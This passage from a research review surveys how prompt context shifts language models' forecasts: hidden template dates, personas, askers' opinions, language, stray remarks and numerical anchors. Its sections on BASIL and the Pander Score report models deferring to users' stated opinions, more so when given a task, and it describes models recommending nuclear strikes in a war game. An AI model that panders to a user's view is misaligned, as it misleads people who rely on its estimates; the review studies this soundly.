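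But a model that fully followed the instruction to pretend its knowledge ended in January 2023 might also have shown a gap. The pretended cutoff was the same for every question, so the model would have had to forecast much further ahead for questions about 2025 than for questions about 2023. The human scores don't rule out this explanation, because people could use current news for both sets.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff can't by itself measure leaked outcomes. Models know more about periods close to their cutoff, which helps them forecast even if they have never seen the outcome. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier ones, by up to 0.061 in Brier score.

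In the study of pretended ignorance, a model that used background knowledge from 2023 or 2024 would also break the instruction. The gap is therefore good evidence that the instruction doesn't reproduce real ignorance, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from remembered outcomes.

A small amount of leaked knowledge can also have a large effect on the score. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, which removes 1 − (1 − w)² of the squared error. Suppose the forecast would be 40% without the leak and the event happens, so the squared error is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, reduces the error to 0.09, removing three quarters of it. A remaining gap of 52% therefore doesn't mean that models kept using 52% of what they knew.

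Zhang and Stadie tested whether a model's accuracy changes suddenly at its cutoff. A sudden change suggests leaked outcomes, because background knowledge should fade gradually. They found a jump for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, but no significant jump for three other leading models at theirs. The test could have missed small leaks.

These instructions may only partly work because models store the current date in more than one way. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) told a small model what year it was. When they asked it for the year, it gave the stated one for 94.6% of 351 target years. They also gave it phrases such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the year at which its preferred next word changed from the past tense to the present or future. That year matched the stated one only 1.7% of the time. Larger models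 sometimes did better, but none of those tested exceeded about 53%. The study didn't test forecasts, so the link to disobeyed cutoffs is a guess.

### Dates in the hidden prompt

Many prompts contain a date that neither the person asking nor the developer put there. It often comes from the chat template, the code supplied with a model that arranges messages into the text the model receives. The template may read the computer's clock and insert today's date. Companies that run models can also add a date on their own servers. For example, Qwen3's default template contains no date, but the model gave the correct date when researchers reached it through the provider OpenRouter with no system prompt or internet access.

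Two studies measured what happens when only this date changes. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models from Meta, Hugging Face, IBM, Mistral and OpenAI. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and GPT-OSS families, and also ran GPT-5.1 for a week. Both used tasks whose answers don't depend on the date, such as school maths and multiple-choice questions.

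| | Zahran and colleagues | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Nine from 2024 to 2026 | Every day of 2024 |
| Main measure | Share of answers that switch between right and wrong from one date to another | Difference in score between the best and worst dates |
| Typical result | Median of 6.6% | Average of 2.5 points on multiple choice, 7.8 on maths and 4.8 on programming |
| Largest result | 23.7% | 6.1 points on multiple choice, 14.4 on maths and 7.3 on programming |

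Repeated runs with the same date gave identical answers in both studies, so the changes in the open models weren't sampling noise. In the study by Zahran and colleagues, most of the switches cancelled out, and the overall score typically changed by only 2.3 points between two dates. The wording of answers changed far more often than their correctness, with 38% to 81% of answer pairs differing, depending on the model.

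The gap between the best and worst of 366 days exaggerates the effect of an ordinary change of date. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model on one multiple-choice test, the gap was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across dates was about 0.5 points.

The stated date seems to disturb answers slightly rather than inform them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that was consistently better. On multiple-choice questions, a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, which is about chance. Rewording the system prompt changed scores about as much as changing the date did. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, and changing how many requests the computer processed together switched 4.2%.

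Extreme dates can reduce performance more. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that changed a model's output most, including dates centuries away. A date in the year 3846 lowered the smaller Llama 3.1 model's score on a multiple-choice test by 36.5 points. The Llama models' responses to such dates often contained refusals to answer and doubts about whether the date was right. No realistic date caused a statistically significant drop in scores compared with the baseline date.

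GPT-5.1's scores varied by up to 4 points over seven days in December 2025. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran every test twice each day and got identical scores both times. But they couldn't set the hidden date, so another change to the service between days could have contributed.

Researchers rarely report these dates. Zahran and colleagues found 16 papers at major conferences that had run models whose templates insert the current date. None reported which date appeared in its prompts, although 13 named the type of GPU and 10 gave the temperature or said that the model always chose the most likely token. None of 11 widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards fixed the date by default.

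### What carries over to forecasts

Neither study of hidden dates tested forecasts. Forecasting prompts often pass through the same templates and servers, so they can contain the same unrecorded dates. It is far less clear how much those dates change the probabilities a model gives.

The 6.6% of answers that switched between right and wrong can't be converted into percentage points of probability. If a model gives one option a 51% chance of being correct and the other 49%, a shift of 2 points reverses its answer, but the same shift would barely matter in a probability forecast. A forecast could also move from 60% to 80% without crossing the halfway point, and a score based on right and wrong answers would stay the same.

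The closest evidence concerns confidence in quiz answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the probability a model gave its chosen option with how often such choices were correct. The average mismatch differed by 2.7 points between the best and worst dates, and by 6.2 points in the most extreme case. Models were also less confident in the answers that changed with the date. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, average confidence was 42% for answers that changed and 84% for those that didn't. Many forecasting questions have no clear answer, so forecasts might also be sensitive to the date. But these confidence figures are token probabilities, whereas a forecast is usually a number the model writes out.

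Forecasts also need a different remedy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible, which makes sense for a maths test, but a forecaster usually needs to know the date, and a wrong date can do more harm than an irrelevant one. Llama 3.1's template inserts 26 July 2024 unless the user supplies another date. Suppose someone had used it on 31 October 2024 to forecast whether an event with a 2% chance of happening each month would happen by the end of the year. The correct forecast would have been about 4%, but a model that relied on the template's date would have given about 10%.

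## Do a persona or details about the asker change forecasts?

A persona or details about the asker sometimes change forecasts, and the effect seems to depend mostly on whether the added text expresses an opinion. Neutral biographies of economists made almost no difference to one model's economic forecasts, while roles that came with political views or forecasting rules had larger effects. When askers state their own opinion, many models' answers move towards it, but by very different amounts.

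### Economists' biographies

Researchers have tried to reproduce central banks' regular surveys of professional forecasters by having a language model play each forecaster. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, did this for the European Central Bank's survey, using 2,368 descriptions of economists from PersonaHub, a collection of about 370 million synthetic biographies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played every economist in each of 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025, forecasting inflation, core inflation, economic growth and unemployment. Every prompt also contained the bank's latest press release and recent economic figures. For comparison, the model also forecast each round 100 times with no biography.

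The biographies did not measurably improve accuracy. Errors with and without them differed by 0.01 percentage points on average (p = 0.31). If the forecasts are independent, these figures imply a 90% confidence interval for the difference within about 0.04 points of zero. Most errors were between 0.1 and 1.3 points.

A comparison of accuracy can miss the effect of biographies that push forecasts in opposite directions, so the spread of the forecasts is more informative. For current-year inflation, the standard deviation in a typical round was 0.030 percentage points among the personas and 0.164 among the human forecasters. For long-term unemployment, it was 0.024 among the personas and 0.582 among the humans. The prompt asked for one decimal place, so the standard deviation would be 0.030 if nine in ten personas answered 2.0% and the rest answered 2.1%. Some of this spread is probably sampling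 noise, because the researchers set the temperature to 1.

Forecasts that vary this little are a poor imitation of a human panel's. People disagree partly because they have different information and use different methods, and a short biography provides neither. But for anyone who wants a stable forecast, near-unanimity is the right result, because every persona had the same press release and figures.

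The choice of biographies helps explain this result. Iadisernia and Camassa kept only those that mentioned the euro area, dealt seriously with monetary policy and expressed no opinion. Their filter rejected an economist who was optimistic about US growth and a technologist who thought central banks' influence on financial markets was holding growth back. Personas like these would have been the most likely to change a forecast.

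### Roles that imply a different forecast

Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, had GPT-4o mini imitate real members of a US panel and found that including personal details improved accuracy slightly. The prompt gave each forecaster's name, university, degree, job title, employer, place of work and country of origin, using public sources such as LinkedIn profiles. It also included current economic data and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. Leaving out those earlier forecasts made accuracy much worse. In a summary of the work, Hansen and colleagues report that their simulated panel, unlike the European one, also reproduced the spread of the human panel's forecasts.

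Real names may account for part of this. A model that has read a forecaster's interviews or published forecasts could use them when it sees the name, so the name would give it information as well as a role. Most of the forecasts covered 1999 to 2023, and the model's knowledge ran to October 2023. Hansen and colleagues tested whether the model could recall past economic figures, and its errors were 16 times as large as in its current-quarter forecasts. But that test doesn't show what the model knew about the forecasters.

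Political roles had a clearer effect. According to Iadisernia and Camassa, a 2024 study by Ali Zarifhonarvar gave models a political orientation and a social background, and the models' inflation expectations then showed a partisan bias like the one in surveys of people.

*How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) compared seven roles in forecasts of the US and global job markets by GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models. For annual job postings in 2024 and 2025, the average squared error was 951 for an "HR Manager" and 1,636 for an "AI Specialist". For short-range forecasts of AI-related jobs, the average ranged from 1,496 for a general analyst to 7,987 for a "Policy Researcher". The median error for the policy role was only 2,214, so a few extreme forecasts produced much of that gap.

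These roles included forecasting instructions as well as job titles. The HR manager's prompt told the model to cap implausible jumps from year to year, and the economist's prompt included the words "Dampen extremes and smooth trajectories." A model that follows such instructions should produce different numbers. Osborn and colleagues also didn't report results without a role, so their comparison shows which roles did better than others but not whether having a role helped.

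The experiment with the most explicit role was about past events. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two countries' accounts of historical disputes. In disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the Chinese account 19% of the time. When told it was a Chinese patriot and should answer from the Chinese perspective, it did so 95% of the time. The model was following instructions, so this is little evidence of how it would respond to a role that is irrelevant to the answer.

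Across these experiments, answers moved more when the role implied more about what the answer should be. But the experiments also differed in how much other information the prompts contained. The job-market prompts included little besides a role and a series of past figures, while both simulations of professional panels included a lot of economic information, which may have reduced the role's effect. A cleaner test would compare forecasts made using the same biography with and without an added opinion.

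It is also unclear whose forecast the researchers were asking for. Hansen and colleagues' prompt requests "your best numeric forecasts", but by then "you" refers to the panel member. As with the cautious underwriter above, a change in the forecast could mean that the model was following its instructions.

All of these forecasting studies used models from 2024 or earlier and collected point forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested event probabilities, and its 38 prompts included a short superforecaster role. It is still unknown whether current models respond to biographies and political roles in the same way.

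### The asker's opinion

A prompt can also describe the person who will read the forecast. "Explain this to a nervous homeowner" should change the tone of an answer about flood risk but not the probability. "Reassure a nervous homeowner" is a less clear case, because a lower probability would be reassuring. A prompt that states the asker's opinion doesn't tell the model to reassure anyone, so a change in the forecast is easier to interpret, provided that the tester can separate deference to the asker from a reasonable response to evidence.

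Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, designed a test to do this. They study sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They ask for the same probability under three conditions. For a question about whether a negotiation will end in a deal, the added text might be:

| Condition | Added text |
|---|---|
| No opinion | None |
| Third party's opinion | "Emma believes there will be a deal." |
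| User's opinion | "I believe there will be a deal." |

If the forecast rises when an opinion is attributed to Emma, the model may be treating the opinion as evidence. If it rises further when the same opinion is attributed to the user, the additional rise is deference, unless the user is better informed than Emma.

The separation isn't perfect. Someone who asks about a negotiation may know more about it than a stranger does, which would justify part of the further rise. But Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only Emma's view may hint that the user shares it. The third-party condition would then already include some deference, so the last comparison would understate it.

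The table gives the changes in log-odds that the researchers measured when they asked each model directly for a probability, at a temperature of zero. The last column converts the change from Emma to the user into a probability, for a model that would have answered 50% in the third-party condition.

| Model | No opinion to third party | Third party to user | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
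| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

The change from third party to user was statistically significant for all six models. It was also positive for all six when the researchers sampled five answers per question, although the sizes differed. In a smaller check on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, "I'm pretty sure" had a larger effect than "I think".

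GPT-4o mini's log-odds were 0.40 higher when the prompt included the user's opinion than when it included no opinion, but most of that rise also occurred when the opinion was attributed to someone else. A test without this third-party condition would have counted the whole rise as deference. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model's log-odds rose by 0.55, and none of that rise occurred in the third-party condition.

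But changing a forecast because of a third party's opinion isn't necessarily reasonable either. By the same calculation as for the battery remark, a rise of 0.32 in log-odds would be justified only if Emma, known only by her first name, were about 38% more likely to expect a deal when one is coming than when it isn't. That could be true if she has followed the talks, but the prompt doesn't include that information.

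Training can reduce deference to the user without making a model less responsive to opinions in general. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on its own answers that came closest to obeying Bayes' rule. The extra effect of the user's opinion, compared with a third party's, fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the trained model still moved a long way in response to either one.

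The researchers also tested whether opinions made the models' probabilities less consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives an event a 40% chance and rates a piece of evidence as twice as likely if the event is going to happen. Under Bayes' rule, its forecast should rise to 57% once it has the evidence. If the forecast rises only to 50%, a user's opinion that pushes it to 57% removes the error, though for a bad reason. In the tests, opinions increased Claude Haiku 4.5's average error by 0.032 where its forecast had already moved too far, and reduced the error by 0.091 where the forecast hadn't moved far enough. Overall, its error hardly changed.

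Only one of the study's three tasks was forecasting, in which models predicted how a partly finished conversation would end. In the other two, models judged whether actions were moral and whether they were culturally acceptable. The main results don't separate the tasks. Most of the models were also small or old by current standards.

### The Pander Score

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 more recent models, but measured something slightly different. They took 349 factual claims, such as one about whether social media makes teenagers more anxious, and had AI models write 32 prompts about each, from imaginary users who ranged from sceptical to convinced. Other AI models then estimated how likely the user seemed to think the claim was, based on the prompt, and how likely the tested model seemed to think it was, based on its answer. These judges expressed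 each estimate as a fair price for a bet that pays one dollar if the claim is true.

The Pander Score is the slope of the answer's log-odds on the user's log-odds, multiplied by 100. At a score of 0, the answer doesn't depend on the user's attitude. At 20, it moves a fifth as far in log-odds as the user's attitude does. The percentages in the table are the answers that a user who gives a claim an 80% chance would get at each score, if a user at 50% would get an answer of 50%.

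| Model (August 2026) | Score in conversation | Answer to a user at 80% | Score when given a task | Answer to a user at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 50% | 19 | 57% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 52% | 17 | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 52% | 18 | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 55% | 34 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 56% | 65 | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 60% | 70 | 73% |

Claude Fable 5's deference score in conversation was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so deference isn't inevitable. But all 18 models deferred more when the user assigned a task than when the user asked a question. In one example, a doctor says a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. A model can write the report as requested or point out that the symptoms may be serious. The researchers counted only tasks where an accurate view clearly mattered, because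 a request for debating points, for example, doesn't call for a balanced answer.

This matters for forecasts that people request indirectly. A manager who asks for a budget "given that sales will rise next year", instead of asking whether they will, may never see an estimate of how likely the rise is. The scores suggest that models often accept such a premise even when they would question it in conversation.

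Botas and colleagues tried to exclude evidence by choosing claims on which ordinary users would know nothing that the models didn't, and by removing prompts that contained new facts or arguments. But they had no third-party condition, so a small positive score could partly reflect reasonable weight given to an opinion, although scores as high as GLM-5.2's are hard to justify that way.

The exact scores also depend on which of two AI models wrote the prompts. In conversation, every tested model scored between 8 and 22 points higher on the prompts by GPT-5.4 mini than on those by Gemini 3 Flash, so Claude Fable 5's score near zero is an average of noticeably different results. The ranking of models changed much less between the two sets of prompts.

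The scores also don't show how far a stated probability would move. The judges inferred probabilities from ordinary prose, and a model might write a warmer answer for a convinced user but give the same number when asked for one. The judges' estimates correlated well with those of human readers, though, at 0.77 for the answers and 0.83 for the prompts. The missing forecasting experiment would combine the two methods by asking current models for numerical forecasts of future events under BASIL's three conditions.

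### Location and language

An asker's location is relevant to a question like "Will it rain tomorrow?", but not once the question names the place, as in "Will it rain in Lyon tomorrow?" Hansen and colleagues included a place of work and a country of origin in their personas, but they tested the value of personal characteristics by removing all of them together, so their results don't show what location does by itself.

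The language of a question should also not affect a forecast if the translation preserves the event, the deadline and the criteria for deciding the outcome. Few studies seem to test this directly. *FOReCAst* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, lists its use of only English questions as a limitation, for example. Experiments on outputs other than forecasts provide indirect evidence.

Some of the largest effects come from simulated decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional country in the last round of a strategy game. The country could win at once by launching nuclear weapons, and its opponent couldn't retaliate. Touchent ran each scenario 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

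When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. But when the country would otherwise lose, the rates were 97% in English and 90% in Japanese. When the country was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese (13% of runs) than in English (53%). It launched every time in French and Portuguese.

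Five models showed no such effect. Four of them launched in nearly every run, so language could make little visible difference. The fifth, Gemini Flash 3, launched less often: when it was winning, it launched in 79% of the English runs and 85% of the Japanese ones. The experiment recorded decisions, so a large change in launch rates doesn't imply an equally large change in a probability forecast. The same limitation applies to the right-or-wrong answers in the studies of hidden dates.

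To find out where the effect arose, Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. These are the launch rates when the country was already winning:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning had a larger effect than the language of the prompt. The extra instruction itself also had an effect, because telling the model to do all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93% when the prompt was already in English. Touchent suggests that the instruction led the model to analyse the game more deliberately.

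Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, found that the prompt's language had almost no effect. Four models scored the power of the state and of civil society from 0 to 10 for successive periods of a country's history. Songhori then translated the prompts for five countries, for example into French for France and Persian for Iran. The average scores typically moved by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, and some of that may be sampling noise.

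The models often wrote their reasoning in English even when the prompt was in another language. If the language of the reasoning matters most, as it did in the nuclear game, this could explain why translation changed so little. The task was also more constrained, since the models followed a detailed scoring guide and saw their own scores for earlier periods.

Opinions about a current war varied more. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, half favouring Russia's position and half Ukraine's. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from that with the pro-Russian ones, giving a balance between −100 and 100. The balance was negative, meaning pro-Ukrainian, in every language.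 It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −45.0 in Russian and closest to zero in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.3.

Chupilkin compared the balance in each language with the countries where that language is official, and found that the balances tended to match those countries' public opinion, votes at the United Nations and aid to Ukraine. This may be because models learn different views from texts in different languages, although the study didn't trace any view to the training data. Weaker comprehension of languages with little text online might also pull answers towards the middle of the scale.

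Some of the statements resemble forecasts, such as one about whether Western military aid has improved the prospects for lasting peace. A model that agrees with that statement more in one language than another might also give different probabilities of a ceasefire in the two languages. But agreement with a political statement mixes beliefs about facts with value judgments, whereas a question about a ceasefire has clear criteria and a deadline.

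Language doesn't affect every model in the same direction. In *The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026), six models played different countries and institutions in a maritime crisis, in English or Turkish, and another model rated how threatening their statements were on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 4's average rose from 0.65 in English to 0.77 in Turkish, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.48 to 0.19. The result for GPT-4o was inconclusive. There were only ten games in each language. Each model also always played the same role, so the model, its role and its reactions to the other players may all have contributed to the differences.

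In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of language and model on a larger scale. They had each of 11 models write passages for one side, against it, and from a neutral standpoint on each of 14 political topics in each of 16 languages. They then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Of the variation they could attribute to language, model or topic, 62% involved language and only 12% involved the choice of model.

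However, these systematic differences together accounted for only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was variation among neutral passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. This variation was equally large at a temperature of zero, so random token sampling doesn't explain it. Much of it came from the prompts, which asked for different kinds of text and different aspects of the topic.

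Most of the effect of language also depended on the topic. No language consistently favoured one side, so the researchers could not apply a fixed correction. If forecasts behave in the same way, a language might raise the probability of one election result and lower that of another, and an average over many questions would hide both shifts. A tester who translates forecasting questions should therefore examine each one separately, with a paraphrase in the original language as a control.

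## Do stray remarks and unrelated numbers change forecasts?

In the main experiment on this question, six of seven short remarks made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of stock returns less coherent, so those six must have changed at least some forecasts. Numbers that the prompt described as random had little effect on the answers of some leading models from 2026, but these were answers to factual questions, which a model may already have learned.

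### Seven notes and 14 questions

The remark about the phone battery comes from this experiment. Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between mid-August and late December 2025 and two stocks for each date, making 100 "stock-days". All the dates fall after the release of GPT-OSS-120B on 5 August 2025, so the model could not have learned the returns in training.

The study divided the next day's scaled return into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and at least 1. Each event was a combination of these ranges, such as a return that is either below −1 or at least 1. Of the 16 possible combinations, the study left out the empty one and the one that covers every return, leaving 14 events. The model forecast each event in a separate session, to four decimal places. Five passes produced 7,000 answers for each version of the prompt.

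Seven versions added a note from the person requesting the forecast:

| Content of the note | Wording | Significant rise in incoherence? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal detail | "I had coffee this morning, by the way." | Yes |
| Unrelated number | "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." | Yes |
| Investment | About 10% of the asker's savings are in the company | Yes |
| Anxiety | "I'm honestly pretty scared about what this stock might do next." | Yes |
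| Optimism | "I'm feeling really optimistic about this." | Yes, one of the two largest |
| Uninformed guess | "my gut says the probability is around 70%" | Yes, one of the two largest |
| Gambling | "I love gambling and taking big risks" | Not reported as significant |

### Finding the largest guaranteed profit

With only an event and its complement, a bettor can see at once whether the two forecasts sum to 1. With 14 overlapping events, there are many more ways to combine bets, so Andrews and Sarkar used a computer to find the best one. Let p_i be the forecast for event i, and let M_ij be 1 if event i includes range j and 0 if not. The bettor stakes b_i on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it. If the return falls in range j, the bettor gains the sum of b_i(M_ij − p_i) over all the events. The arbitrage profit is

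max over b of [ min over j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ]

where the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. The computer looks for the bets whose worst result is as good as possible. This is a linear program, a type of problem with standard, exact methods of solution.

In one unusually incoherent set of answers, the probabilities were 0.4000 for a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for a return from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for a return from −1 to 1. The first two should sum to the third, but they sum to 0.7833. The best strategy is to buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. This earns 0.0111 whatever the stock does.

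The same number also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Raising each of the two narrow forecasts by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 would make them coherent. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this holds in general. When the profit is 0.0111, the whole set can be made coherent without moving any forecast by more than 1.11 percentage points, and no smaller limit would work.

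Without any note, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit was 0.002067 per unit staked, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. Moving each forecast by about 0.2 percentage points would therefore usually have made the set coherent. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places can account for at most 0.00005 of the profit.

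### How a remark makes forecasts incoherent

Andrews and Sarkar report that irrelevant details can increase incoherence about tenfold, which would put the largest profits at roughly 0.02. They show the size of each note's effect only in a chart.

Simply moving forecasts towards a mentioned number would be enough to produce such a rise. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.30 and that of its complement is 0.70. The asker mentions 70% in both sessions, and each time the model moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards that number. Its forecast is then 0.38 for the event and still 0.70 for the complement, for a total of 1.08. A bettor who sells a ticket on each is guaranteed a profit of 0.04 per unit staked.

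If the same pull affected all 14 forecasts, the bettor could do better by selling one ticket on each of the four single ranges. The probabilities of those ranges should sum to 1 but would sum to 1.36, giving a profit of 0.09 per unit staked. If each forecast moves a fraction w of the way towards 70%, the profit is 0.45w. A pull of only 4% would raise a forecast of 15% to just 17.2%, but it would produce a profit of 0.018, nearly nine times the baseline. The relative increase is large mainly because the baseline is so low.

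This calculation assumes that the number causes the incoherence, but the coffee remark, which contains no number, also raised incoherence significantly. Some of the battery remark's effect may therefore come from adding any note at all. The coffee remark could serve as a control for this, but the reported tests compare each note only with the baseline.

The meaning of the two notes with the largest effects can also change with the question. When the model forecasts an event, "the probability is around 70%" refers to that event. In the session about the complement, the same words refer to the complement, so the two prompts contain different opinions. Even a model that gave the guess very little weight could then produce incoherent forecasts. Suppose people are 5% more likely to make such a guess when the event they are asking about is going to happen. Under Bayes' rule, the forecasts of 0.30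 and 0.70 should rise to 0.310 and 0.710. The profit is then 0.010, about five times the baseline, even though both updates are reasonable. The optimism note is similarly ambiguous, because "this" could mean the stock or the event in question.

The other notes mean the same thing in all 14 sessions. Even if an investor's savings or fears were evidence about the company, that evidence would be the same for every question, so the forecasts should still be consistent with one another. Andrews and Sarkar make this point about most of their notes. For these notes, their method has an advantage over an ordinary test of invariance because the tester can call the result a fault without first settling whether the remark was relevant.

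### What the measure misses

Forecasts can change between contexts and stay coherent within each, as with Model A earlier, so arbitrage profit does not measure the context shift. The gambling note might have changed forecasts in this way without raising the profit.

A rise in the profit does set a lower limit on the shift, however. If no forecast moved by more than 1 point, the profit could not rise by more than 0.01. An average rise of 0.018 would therefore mean that the largest shift among the 14 forecasts averaged at least 1.8 points. Sampling noise probably accounts for little of that, since GPT-OSS-120B usually repeated its answers exactly. The real shifts could be much larger than this limit. Comparing each forecast with the baseline forecast for the same event would measure the context shift directly from the same data.

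### Other changes to the prompt

Relevant text made the forecasts less coherent too:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Adds how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Adds a procedure: count past returns in each range, then adjust by judgment | Much higher |
| Names the company | Somewhat higher |
| Names the company and adds a news headline about it | Much higher |
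| Adds a second stock's returns | Higher |
| Asks about two events with little logical connection | Higher |

A headline may well justify a new forecast, but the model's forecasts should still be coherent with one another. The rises in incoherence after the stray remarks are therefore not specific to irrelevant text. This model's forecasts may generally become less coherent as the prompt gets more complicated.

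Prompt length can't be the whole explanation, because adding the past frequencies also lengthened the prompt but lowered the profit. The frequencies weren't new information, since the model could have counted them from the 60 returns it already had. In a related test, the model's forecasts for the first day were significantly more coherent when the introduction asked it to think about the next three days rather than the next two. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, and averaging repeated answers reduced it modestly.

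The profit also depends on which questions are included. Adding events to a set can raise the profit but never lower it, because the bettor can always ignore the new ones. When Andrews and Sarkar added events that combined the returns of two stocks, the average profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the baseline itself. Profits from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare.

Andrews and Sarkar tested all of these variants on one model and one kind of question. They chose GPT-OSS-120B partly because early trials suggested that it was unusually coherent, and it turned out to be the most coherent of their 15 models. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.1994 without any note. Stray remarks might disturb such a model more, or they might make little difference because its forecasts are already so inconsistent. The experiment doesn't show which, or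 whether the remarks would have the same effect on forecasts of elections or floods.

### Unrelated numbers as anchors

In psychology, an anchor is a number that pulls estimates towards it. In a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues, legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. The average sentence was 5.28 months when the dice totalled 3 and 7.81 months when they totalled 9. The difference of 2.53 months is 42% of the six-point difference between the rolls.

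Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted this experiment for Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The prompt stated the sum of two dice and then described a shoplifting case, with possible sentences from 3 to 9 months. The researchers collected 500 responses for each sum and calculated an average sentence from the probabilities. The average was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9, an increase of 0.3 months, or 5% of the 6-point difference between the sums. The longest average, 6.81 months, followed a 12, but the average fell as the sum rose from 2 to 4.

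Jev's probabilities were often less stable than its choices. In another test, Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether to invest in an unattractive project, with and without a statement that money had already gone into it. All 2,000 responses rejected the investment. But in the classic version of the problem, the statement raised the probability Jev gave to investing from 1% to about 6.5%, averaged over the two orders of the answers. In a rewritten version, the probability rose from zero to about 9%.

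Earlier work found anchoring in language models across many tasks, but much of it measured the direction of the effect more than its size. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), the answers of several GPT models moved in the same direction as the hints in 151 of 162 comparisons. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that anchoring was widespread but weaker in larger models and in models that reason before answering. However, having a given model reason for longer may not help. Across the seven models in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), anchoring was the only tested bias that ran in the same direction as in people, and longer deliberation did not reduce it.

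*Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026) found that models resisted anchors better when they were confident, whether or not they were right. If the same holds for forecasts, anchors should have the most influence on questions without a clear answer, and results from factual questions could understate the problem. Researchers have also begun to look for the internal causes of anchoring, including in small Qwen and Llama models (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, 2026).

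### The same number from two sources

The tests of opinions kept the content fixed and changed its source, and the same method works for numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used it on 50 factual questions with numerical answers, after publishing the hypotheses and analysis methods. For each question, the high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true answer was higher or lower. Another attributed the same number to a reliable reference source.

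Jhang measured the influence of the anchors on each question with an index:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

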